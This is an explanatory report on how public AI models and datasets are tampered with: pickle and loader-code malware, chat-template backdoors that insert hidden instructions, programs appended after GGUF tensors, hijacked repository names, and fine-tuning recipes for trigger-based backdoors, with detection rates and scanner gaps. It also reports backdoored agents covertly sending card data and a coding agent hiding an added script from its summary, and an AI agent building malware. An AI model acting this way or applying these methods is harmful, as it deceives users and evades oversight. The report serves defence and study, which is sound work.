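# Backdoored public models and poisoned public datasets: how they are tampered with and how far tampering can be detected

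## How models and datasets are shared, and what can be wrong with them

A public AI model is a folder of files that anyone can download, run and change. Training a large model from scratch takes more computing power and data than most organisations have, so many teams start from a model somebody else trained and adjust it with data somebody else collected. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the defining feature of the present generation of models is that one general system serves as the base for many products. An artefact is a published model, adapter or dataset that others download and reuse, and a reusing team is a group that builds on an artefact it did not make. Such a team saves months of work, but it did not choose the training data, watch the training or see who edited the files afterwards.

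Most models and datasets are shared through hubs, public sites where anyone can publish them. Hugging Face has been the main hub for models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its download history. Each model or dataset there has its own repository, which is a version-controlled folder, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. On 26 November 2026 the site held 3,273,389 public model repositories, according to Düzgün, who scanned all of them for malicious files (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

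Sources disagree on how many datasets Hugging Face hosts. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, gave figures of 500,000 datasets and more than 18 million users. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, put the number of datasets at one million by August 2026. The higher figure is more likely, because Hugging Face (2026) had already reported more than 500,000 datasets for the previous year.

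According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, and roughly 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. A popular base model therefore has thousands of users who might notice something odd, while a little-known author's adapter for a narrow task may have only a few dozen.

### What a download contains

A model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A current language model has billions of them. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint, and it comes in one of several file formats. Pickle, an old Python format, can run code when loaded. Safetensors holds only numbers and a header. GGUF, common for running models on one's own computer, stores weights and settings in one file. Publishers often also offer quantized copies, which use fewer bits per weight so that the model runs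 on smaller hardware.

The weights come with several small files that few people open. The configuration lists the model's dimensions and specifies which software the loading program should use. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces on which the model computes. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. As Düzgün explains, the software runs it before every reply, and it is stored inside a GGUF file or, for other formats, in a separate file. Some repositories also include Python loader code for model designs that standard software does not support.

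Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It often produces an adapter, a small set of added matrices that changes the model's behaviour without replacing its weights. In the most common kind, LoRA, the adapter turns a weight matrix W into W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns (16.8 million numbers) and the thin matrices have a width of 16, the adapter adds 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original. People share adapters freely because they take little compute to make and are quick to download.

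A dataset is usually a table of examples. In many datasets, each example has a label, which is an answer or category that the model learns from. A label error is an entry with the wrong label. A good publisher also includes provenance, a record of who made the model or dataset, what they made it from, and whether anyone has altered it since.

### One product, and what its makers take on trust

Suppose five people want to sell an assistant that answers employees' payroll questions. They search the hub for a well-known base model and download the repository whose name and description look right. They are now trusting that the account that published it belongs to the organisation it appears to represent.

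When the team loads the model, any loader code that the configuration points to in the repository runs before the software reads the weights, provided the team has allowed such code to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security firm JFrog found in November 2026, in which a new account offered what looked like a tuned version of a Llama model, but the files contained a program for stealing credentials. Even if the loader code is harmless, the team still relies on the chat template to pass on the conversation without adding anything, and on the weights to keep producing the behavior seen in testing.

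A stranger's adapter, such as one meant to improve a model's manner with anxious customers, raises the same two concerns about the file and the weights it contains. In May 2026, Ali examined a repository whose file names presented it as LoRA weights (*Malicious ML Model Report*, 2026). Loading the files ran shell commands, read sensitive files and opened connections to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

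The team then fine-tunes the model on a public dataset of payroll questions. It trusts that the answers are correct, that the questions contain no real person's salary or bank details, and that nobody planted examples to corrupt models trained on them. It holds back a tenth of the same dataset as a test, so any systematic mistake in the answers also appears in the test, which counts the model as correct when it repeats the mistake.

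Finally, the team makes a quantized copy, trusts it to behave like the version they tested, and ships it. If the team's servers always fetch the newest version of the base model, the team is also trusting every future edit by the publisher. Its customers see one product from one company. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a long chain like this gives any participant a chance to insert harmful behaviour and makes it harder to establish afterwards who was responsible.

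### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a certain condition. The condition is the trigger: a phrase, a date, a file path. What the attacker wants to happen once the trigger appears is the payload. Write x for the input, y for the output and P(y | x) for the probability that the model gives y in reply to x. A backdoored model then follows two different distributions:

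P(y | x) = T(y | x), if x contains the trigger

P(y | x) = B(y | x), otherwise

B is the baseline, the spread of answers an untampered model would give, and T is the target distribution the attacker chose. T may be a single label for an image classifier, or a tendency such as writing insecure code for a language model. Real models fit the two lines only approximately, which is why researchers need the rates defined later.

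*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple case. The experimenters fine-tuned a small open model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, for example, the model should reply Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, the experimenters put a short phrase before the question and changed the desired reply to agree with the user. The finished model corrects people until the phrase appears, and then it agrees with whatever they suggest. Ordinary use does not reveal the phrase, and a tester would have to guess it, which is hard because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases.

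Poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It is one way to make a backdoor, but crude poisoning may only make a model worse at everything, without any trigger. An attacker who has the weights can also write a backdoor into them directly, without poisoning any data. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests both kinds of backdoor.

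One of the two founding papers, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), describes a street-sign detector that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs about 90% of the time when they carried a yellow square. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. The other, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), shows that an attacker does not need access to the training process. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 taught a face-recognition system to identify images with a chosen visual pattern as a particular person, with more than 90% success.

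Since then researchers have tried many kinds of trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) lists faint blended patterns, triggers based on an image's meaning and triggers that differ from one input to the next. Backdoored language models include "sleeper agents", which are trained to act normally until they encounter a cue such as a date. A backdoor can be planted months before it is used. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, treats this delay as a recurring feature of the attacks it covers.

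### Four rates

Of the four common measures, two describe a backdoored model and two describe a tool for detecting one. Suppose a tester who knows the trigger sends a model 200 prompts that contain it and 1,000 that do not. The model produces the payload for 190 of the triggered prompts and 5 of the ordinary ones. Suppose also that a detector examines 50 tampered models and 1,000 clean ones, and flags 40 of the tampered models and 20 of the clean ones.

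| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears | 190 / 200 = 95% |
| False trigger rate | Share of ordinary inputs on which the payload appears anyway | 5 / 1,000 = 0.5% |
| Detection rate | Share of tampered artefacts that the detector flags | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of clean artefacts that the detector wrongly flags | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |

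*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) observes that most of the literature focuses on attack success rate, and most attacks aim to make it as high as possible. But both low and high rates can mislead. An attacker who can send the trigger a hundred times may be content with a 5% success rate. A high rate means little if the model often produces the payload anyway, so the false trigger rate should be reported with it. The false trigger rate also matters to the attacker, because a payload that appears in ordinary use may reveal the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes two ways a backdoor can affect inputs it was not meant to affect: inputs that resemble the trigger can activate it, and some inputs with no trigger also get a changed answer.

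Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when a detector scans a whole model hub. Suppose a detector catches 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Run on all 3.27 million models on Hugging Face, it would produce about 65,000 false alarms. If 100 of those models had backdoors, it would find 80 of them, and roughly one alarm in 800 would be real. A team checking three models before reusing one has a much easier problem than a hub does, but a clean result doesn't rule out tampering, because the detector misses one in five backdoored models.

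### Where the fault comes from

A hostile publisher has the most power of any attacker, since he controls all of the training or sets the weights by hand before uploading the model. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a victim who doesn't know the trigger, the target or the details of training, and who has no trusted clean model for comparison. A model's presence on Hugging Face doesn't prove that it was vetted. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left others like it online.

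A hostile data contributor tampers with a model indirectly, by adding malicious examples to a dataset that someone else later trains on. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the victim's model nor the rest of the training data, and they had in mind an insider on a data-collection team. If a public dataset accepts contributions from anyone, the attacker doesn't need to be an insider.

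Other attackers hijack or imitate a trusted account. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI release, copied the description almost word for word and included a file that fetched password-stealing software. It reached the hub's trending list, and its counter showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face took it down. The number of victims is unknown because the counter doesn't record how many people downloaded the files. Attackers could also break into the hub that stores the files. Stokel-Walker notes that AI agents hacked Hugging Face itself earlier in 2026.

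An honest mistake can look exactly like an attack. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of ready-made models, which listed 39 of them. One model did not match its published checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the checksum.

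Honest error is probably by far the largest source of wrong labels and private content. An attacker who wants a working backdoor has good reason to keep the rest of the dataset accurate, since a model that performs badly attracts attention. Scattered wrong labels come instead from tired annotators, ambiguous categories and automatic labelling, and their number grows with the dataset. Private material gets in because programs copy web pages in bulk and nobody reads the result. Cleaning up afterwards is hard even for careful people: Casper and colleagues list cost, filter errors, the many languages of the internet and the fact that harmfulness depends on context. So a team can choose a reputable publisher, verify every checksum and still receive thousands of wrong labels.

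### Why weights resist ordinary software review

A reviewer of ordinary software can read the line of code that checks for a secret password, but a model's weights contain no such line. The backdoored networks built by Gu and colleagues had the same structure as clean ones and differed only in the values of their weights. Recovering a hidden condition from those values requires research methods that sometimes give wrong results.

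Testing helps less than it does with software, because a model with a backdoor passes any test that leaves out the trigger. Comparing versions also helps less, because a colleague can read the three lines a programmer changed, but even harmless fine-tuning can shift millions of weights at once. Checksums and digital signatures, which Gu and colleagues recommended, work for models as they do for software, but they show only that a file is the one the publisher released, so a hostile publisher can supply a valid checksum for a backdoored model.

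Software users have another safeguard because they can rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the copy they received. To do the same with a model, they would need the full training data, the exact training procedure and enough computing power, and publishers seldom release the first two. Downloadable models are also harder to recall. A company that runs its own model can withdraw it quickly, but Casper and colleagues write that no reliable method exists to stop people using and sharing weights they have already downloaded.

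By contrast, the small files that come with the weights (loader code, configuration and chat templates) are ordinary text, so a reviewer can read them line by line.

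## Model files that run code or carry hidden instructions

Attackers exploit the fact that few people read the small files that come with a model's weights. Some of these files can run a program on a team's computer while the model loads. A chat template can add instructions to a conversation without the user seeing them, and a GGUF file can hold extra data at its end that no loader reads. None of these methods changes the weights, so the model can answer ordinary questions as well as the original.

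### Code that runs on loading

Pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects, is dangerous because loading a file can run code. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a simple virtual machine inside Python. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on a stack. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the stack. Legitimate files need this ability because Python can often rebuild a complicated object only by calling the function that made it. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can call, so a malicious file can call one that runs system commands. This happens while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

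Such a file doesn't need to come with a working model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository from March 2026 that posed as a Qwen2 language model but held only a 10.2 KB pickle file. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. The security company Rapid7 has found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that install remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control a computer from afar.

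Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the library that reads most of these files, accepts only weights and a short list of harmless objects unless the user changes the setting. Older versions lack this default, and it does not protect programs that call Python's own pickle loader directly.

Attackers can also put malicious code in the Python loader code that some repositories include. The model's configuration names the classes to load from it, and Hugging Face's Transformers library loads them only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The code then runs with all of the user's permissions. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, treat this as a critical weakness of model hubs in general, including ModelScope and OpenCSG.

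A campaign that the firm Pluto Security reported in October 2026 depended on this option. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the attacker published 31 repositories from seven accounts, starting in September, and passed them off as small Qwen2 test models. The targets were people who run models on their own GPU servers with the programs Xinference and GPUStack. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever somebody stopped it. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

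The credential-stealing model that JFrog reported on 24 November 2026 combined several methods of attack. JFrog's researchers traced it to ARTEX, an AI hacking agent running on GPT-5.4. According to ThreatRoundup, the configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files held the same program, and the chat template tried to break out of the software that renders it. The program collected passwords and access keys and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled, a connection that is easy to overlook on a server that contacts Hugging Face all day.

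The agent then tested the program on its own build machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran there and published the agent's own OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, offered a second model with no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

Safetensors removes the pickle problem because a loader copies the file's numbers into memory without executing any instructions. The file's header lists each tensor (a block of numbers such as a matrix) with its name, number type, shape and position. But the format covers only the weights file. The Python files, configuration, tokenizer and chat template beside it work as before, and the weights themselves can still be backdoored. Pluto's most popular fake had no weights, so a "safetensors only" rule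 would not have applied to it unless the rule also refused Python files.

On 4 June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model's configuration file run code during a routine load. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that it worked even with `trust_remote_code` set to false, the setting organisations use to vet unfamiliar models safely. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026), so teams running those versions were exposed even if they followed the official guidance. Loading a dataset can carry the same kind of risk. In July 2026 attackers used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's own data-processing system, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

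### What hub scanners check, and what they miss

Hugging Face scans uploads in four layers, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026): a search for the signatures of known malware, a check for dangerous pickle instructions, an analysis of model formats by the firm Protect AI, and a JFrog scan for vulnerabilities in binary files. These tools read files without running them. A pickle scanner, for example, reports any instruction that imports a function outside an expected set.

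Scanners do catch malicious uploads. In 2024 JFrog's researchers found roughly 100 uploads that performed hidden actions when loaded, and they called 10 of them "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica report reposted by l33tdawg (2024). Most of the others were harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. People learn to ignore alarms from a scanner that cannot tell a demonstration from an attack. The Next Web (2026) reports that JFrog's scanner later removed 96% of the false positives in malicious-model detection, but that figure does not measure how many hostile files the scanner misses.

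Several kinds of malicious model file can get past scanners. Signature searches recognise only programs that somebody has already catalogued. A scanner also has to interpret a file the same way the loader does, and an attacker can look for files on which the two differ. The Next Web describes nullifAI, a technique designed to defeat the scans. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the security firm ReversingLabs found it in Hugging Face models that opened reverse shells.

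Python loader code is harder still, because a script that downloads something and starts a process may be a legitimate installer. In the Pluto case, the Protect AI and JFrog scanners looked for known malware and risky file formats and did not flag what the Python code did. HiddenLayer found that the script in the repository that imitated OpenAI in May 2026 fetched its command from a public website for storing text. The command was therefore never in the repository, and the attacker could replace it without editing any files there.

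Hugging Face checks some files late or with only some of its scanners. When the researchers found the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026, it had been online for three days, and every scanner had either returned "No issue" or still had the file in its queue. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to the company's documentation. A model with nine billion weights takes 4.5 GB at four bits per weight and still exceeds the limit at two bits, so the large, opaque files that most need a virus scan often don't get one.

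### What a chat template can add

A chat template turns a conversation into one long text sequence for the model, with markers that show who wrote each part. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small language with conditions, loops and text handling. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, gives the template the whole conversation and each speaker's role (user, assistant or system). System messages hold the product operator's standing instructions, and developers train models to give them priority. The chat window displays only the messages, so anything the template adds reaches the model without appearing on screen.

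In 2024 a researcher showed that a popular Python package for running GGUF models rendered their templates with no restrictions, so a template could run any code on the machine. The developers fixed the flaw by confining templates to a sandbox, an environment with no access to the rest of the system. The template that ARTEX published was designed to escape from such a sandbox. According to ThreatRoundup, it fails against the Transformers library, but servers that use plain Jinja remain vulnerable.

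A sandbox does nothing about added text, since adding text is what a template is for. Let m be a conversation and F(m) the text that the original template makes of it. The attacker picks a trigger phrase t and an instruction p, and replaces F with a new template G:

G(m) = p followed by F(m), if the user's latest message contains t

G(m) = F(m), otherwise

This is a full backdoor, even though it requires no training. It is also more precise than a backdoor in the weights. Without the trigger, the original and altered templates produce identical text, so testing on ordinary questions cannot tell them apart. With the trigger, the altered template always inserts the instruction, though the model may not follow it. Fogel and colleagues placed the instruction at the top of the prompt, before the operator's system message. Their change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds.

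The researchers then tested how well 18 models from seven families followed a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers. Each model was asked 500 factual questions under four conditions: with the original or the tampered template, and with or without the trigger phrase, a polite request for a precise answer. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the tampered template and the trigger were combined. Either one alone changed accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla moved to the United States in 1881 instead of 1884.

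| Model | Accuracy with original template | Accuracy with tampered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral-8B | 88.4% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

Within a model family, larger models usually obeyed the hidden instruction more. Fogel and colleagues think this is because larger models follow instructions better in general, which would mean that improving a model makes this attack stronger. They say they have not shown cause and effect, and the two Mistral models had very different results despite being close in size, which suggests that other factors matter too. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the leading open models of late 2026 would resist.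 Nothing in the mechanism suggests that they would, since the hidden instruction arrives in the same place as legitimate ones.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to put the attacker's web link into the answer. No model did so without the trigger. With the trigger, the average success rate was about 90% for a visible link, 81% for one hidden in a comment, and 67% for one in encoded form. The attack also worked in four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), with results that differed by less than 5% on average. That comparison used only three of the 18 models, but it's safe to extrapolate to the rest because every engine that applies the template gives the model the same text.

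The harm is greater when the model can act. Fogel and colleagues gave a tampered Qwen3-14B to an unmodified browser agent and asked it to buy two items in a mock shop. The trigger was the wording of a card-payment form, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the card number, security code and address to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three other trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. A coding agent asked to make an application ready for production added a malicious script to the page it had built and didn't mention the script in its summary. These demonstrations had only a handful of runs each, so they show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it succeeds.

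Two standard benchmarks for agents give better estimates. On AgentDojo, which has agents do office and banking tasks, the attack success rate was 60.9% for Mistral-8B, 68.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% for Qwen3-8B, and never above 0.8% without the trigger. Qwen3-8B's low rate is weak evidence that it resists the attack, because in most failures the model either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of room to reason, and the researchers did not find it refusing. On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool 17.2% of the time even with a clean setup, and 33.5% of the time with the trigger. The false trigger rate matters here because about half of the apparent successes would have happened anyway.

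Defences against prompt injection, which is hostile text in a web page or email that an agent reads, hardly helped. They mark off or filter outside material, and the template's instruction isn't part of that material. One defence cut the rate for Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Because a template is text, a team can extract it and compare it line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository, which makes an added condition easy to see. This method needs a trustworthy original, and it also flags every honest change, such as a company's own safety instructions. Fogel and colleagues therefore suggest that hubs scan for templates that loop over the messages, test the user's words against a fixed phrase, and include a system instruction that depends on the result. Such a scanner would have caught their own poisoned files,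 though a determined attacker could disguise the pattern.

Checking the templates by hand may take less work than the number of files suggests. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates among them. People could read that many, and would then need to check only new ones.

The researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face as a test, and a completed scan of one of them did not flag it. They had already reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system, and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for what they download. Seventeen months later, someone used the method in a real attack.

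### Programs hidden after the last tensor

Düzgün found it in a scan of every public model on Hugging Face, which he ran on 26 November 2026 and published on his site Malspark. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), he examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. He found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, which people had downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

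One account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model for security enthusiasts. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for any agent that could run commands on Windows to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Almost any conversation would trigger this, which makes the attack easy to notice but also likely to reach many users, provided that the model obeys and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody knows what it did.

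The other account, Mir2k, combined the template with a feature of the GGUF format. A GGUF file starts with a header, a table of settings and a table of tensors, and the weights follow. The tables state where each tensor begins and how long it is. If the data section starts at byte s, and tensor i begins oᵢ bytes into that section and is nᵢ bytes long, then the model ends at

E = s + the largest value of (oᵢ + nᵢ)

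Engines such as llama.cpp read only the byte ranges listed in the file's tables and ignore anything after the last one. An attacker can append a whole program there, and the model will load and answer as before. A checker can detect the addition by comparing the end of the last range with the length of the file. The safetensors loader makes this comparison itself and rejects any file where the two differ, as Düzgün explains. But this check can't stop someone from hiding data in the weights themselves, as researchers did in 2021 when they wrote malware into the least significant bits of a model's weights.

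Mir2k appended an 11.47 MB Windows program to each of two models. In one, the program was compressed, which removes the byte patterns that antivirus software recognises. Neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the live files. The program steals browser passwords, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency while the computer is idle. It can't start by itself, because the software that runs the model doesn't read the appended data. The template therefore contained an instruction for the model to open every reply with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If a user ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it.

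Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced the templates on the 26th. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the account rewrote both templates twice that day, about nine hours apart. Anyone who had read the template on the 25th would have found nothing wrong, and a server that always fetches the newest version would have downloaded the malicious one a day later. A team that pins one exact version of a file avoids the switch, though it may still be storing the hidden program.

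Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. Ollama's library still offered a copy of one timdedid model that day, and KIberblick found that its checksum matched the malicious file's. Taking a model off one hub doesn't remove it from the others, or from the computers of people who already have it.

### Borrowed and abandoned names

Most of these attacks needed a victim to choose the wrong repository. Attackers have several ways to encourage this, and the simplest is to copy a name. Hugging Face addresses have two parts, an account and a model, and many people look only at the second. The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter kept the model's name and changed the account to "Open-OSS". Its description was copied from the original, except that it told users to download the folder and run a script themselves. The attack therefore didn't need a weakness in a model format, but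 it worked only on Windows. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under another account with a nearly identical script, most of them named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

On 22 November, Mir2k also created twelve empty repositories named after models that did not exist yet, such as Qwen4-27B, presumably to appear among the first search results when those models were released. The two repositories that Mir2k did fill, and all three from timdedid, were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Such versions aren't malicious in themselves, but the original developer often doesn't offer them, so people who want one usually have to trust a stranger and have no official copy to compare it with.

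An attacker can also take over a real model's address. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this weakness in 2025. When an owner deletes an account, someone else may be able to register its name. If the new owner creates a model with the same name as the old one, every script, tutorial or product that still uses the address leads to the new owner's files. When an owner instead moves a model to a different account, the hub redirects the old address to the new one. But if the old account name later becomes free, whoever registers it can end the redirection by putting a model at the old address. In both cases, even users who typed the address correctly and carefully checked the publisher a year earlier can receive the attacker's files.

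Checking names carefully helps users avoid imitations, but it is little use against a reused name, because the name is correct even though a stranger now controls it. A team that requests an exact past version gets an error message instead of the stranger's file, which is a good reason to store that version's identifier along with the address.

### What download counts show

News reports about these cases lead with download counts, and some headlines turn them into victims. The figures support much less than that.

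| Case | Reported | Repositories | Downloads shown | Evidence about victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of OpenAI | 7 May 2026 | 1, and 6 related | about 244,000 | None published |
| Fake Qwen2 models | October 2026 | 31 | over 32,000 | About $5,000 mined; nine machines seen mining |
| ARTEX agent | 24 November 2026 | 13 | Not reported | No stolen data found from outside victims |
| Mir2k and timdedid | 27 November 2026 | 5 | 2,428, later 2,807 | None published |

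An attacker can inflate a repository's download count. The OpenAI imitation reached its total in under 18 hours. It also collected 667 likes, 657 of them from accounts whose names followed two auto-generated patterns. HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look legitimate. Hive Security nevertheless wrote of 244,000 "download opportunities". A high count on a new repository from an unknown account is better treated as a warning than as a recommendation.

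A genuine download does not always lead to an infection, because a person may fetch a file and never open it, and automated systems fetch files too. Of the 2,428 downloads in the Malspark scan, 1,946 were of Mir2k's models, and an unknown share of those came before the template was made malicious. The later downloads could infect someone only if a user ran the line that the model printed. Düzgün treats the download count as an upper limit on the number of people affected, which is reasonable for people who downloaded directly from Hugging Face but leaves out copies. A company may download a model once and install it on fifty machines, and the Ollama copy had a separate counter, which stood at 173.

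Better evidence comes from the attacker's side. Pluto Security estimated that the main wallet in the Qwen2 campaign had received about $5,000, or about 16 cents per download, which suggests that few downloads led to a miner that ran for long. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. For ARTEX, JFrog checked the places where stolen data would have arrived and found nothing from any outside victim. Both sources are incomplete, but unlike download counts, they record activity on victims' machines.

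### What a clean scan leaves open

Düzgün's scan had five finds among 3.27 million repositories, or about one in 650,000, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of public models that someone has tampered with. All five were GGUF models, and Faisal counted 226,310 GGUF repositories on the hub, so the rate for that format is about one in 45,000. The scan also covers only a single day. Hugging Face had removed ARTEX's repositories two days earlier, and a template that its owner planned to make malicious in December would have looked clean.

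The tricks also differ in how firmly a scan can rule them out. A scanner can calculate where the last tensor should end, so a correct check shows for certain whether that file has extra bytes after it. A scanner can tell almost as reliably whether a pickle file calls unexpected functions, if it reads the file as the loader does. Python code and templates are harder to judge because the same lines can serve a legitimate purpose, and a scan for known patterns finds only what resembles earlier attacks. Düzgün's tool gguf-radar can rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data and leave the weights unchanged. This helps a team worried only about a hidden program, but any backdoor in the weights will remain in the rebuilt file.

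## How a backdoor is trained into a model's weights

A publisher can put a backdoor into a model's weights with ordinary fine-tuning, the same process used to make a harmless assistant. *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), assumes that the publisher chooses the training data, method, trigger and payload but loses all control of the model once it is uploaded. The backdoor then has to work without the publisher's help, for strangers and in software the publisher didn't choose.

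### Training on matched pairs

The publisher starts with ordinary examples, each a request and a good reply. He copies every example and adds the trigger to the copy's request and the payload to its reply, changing nothing else. Then he fine-tunes the model on both the originals and the copies.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, used the standard version to plant their backdoor:

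L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ mₜ log π(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁; θ) ]

θ is the model's weights, sₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word), and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 1 for text the assistant wrote and 0 for the system message and the user's words, and E is the average over the examples. The loss is low when the model predicts the assistant's part of each example well. No term in the formula concerns secrecy or harm, so the backdoor comes entirely from the examples.

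Suppose half the examples contain an extra command and half don't. At the point where the command might begin, a model that doesn't use the trigger can at best guess with 50% probability, so its loss there averages one bit per example. Using the trigger lets the model predict the command almost perfectly and brings that loss close to zero. Training therefore pushes the model towards using the trigger, since the two copies of each example differ in no other part of the input. The same training also teaches the model to be a good assistant when the trigger is absent, because changing an untriggered reply raises the loss on the clean half of the data.

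Syros and colleagues call the clean partners counterfactuals. They suspect that a model trained without them would link the payload to whatever surrounded the trigger, such as the output of a file search, and produce the payload too often.

### Triggers and payloads

A rare string, such as a made-up word, gives an attacker precise control over when the backdoor activates, because almost nobody types it by accident. Somebody has to get the string into the model's input, but this is easier than it sounds with agents. Syros and colleagues put theirs in code repositories, where the agent read it while doing something else.

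An attacker who uses a date as the trigger doesn't have to insert it into the prompt, since many products state the current date in the system message. But a date activates the backdoor for every user at once, which makes discovery more likely. A topic or a name can limit the backdoor to a group of users. In earlier work described by Syros and colleagues, Wan and colleagues used phrases such as "Joe Biden" to shift the sentiment of a model's answers or make it produce nonsense.

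The trigger can also be an ordinary feature of the setting, such as the length of the input or the tools a model can use. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a model whose payload appeared only when it had access to a shell, the program that runs typed commands, so trying the model in a plain chat window would not have revealed the payload. Syros and colleagues used a trigger with two parts, a keyword and a tool found only in the coding program Claude Code. The attack on their larger model succeeded 95.0% of the time with both present and never with only the keyword.

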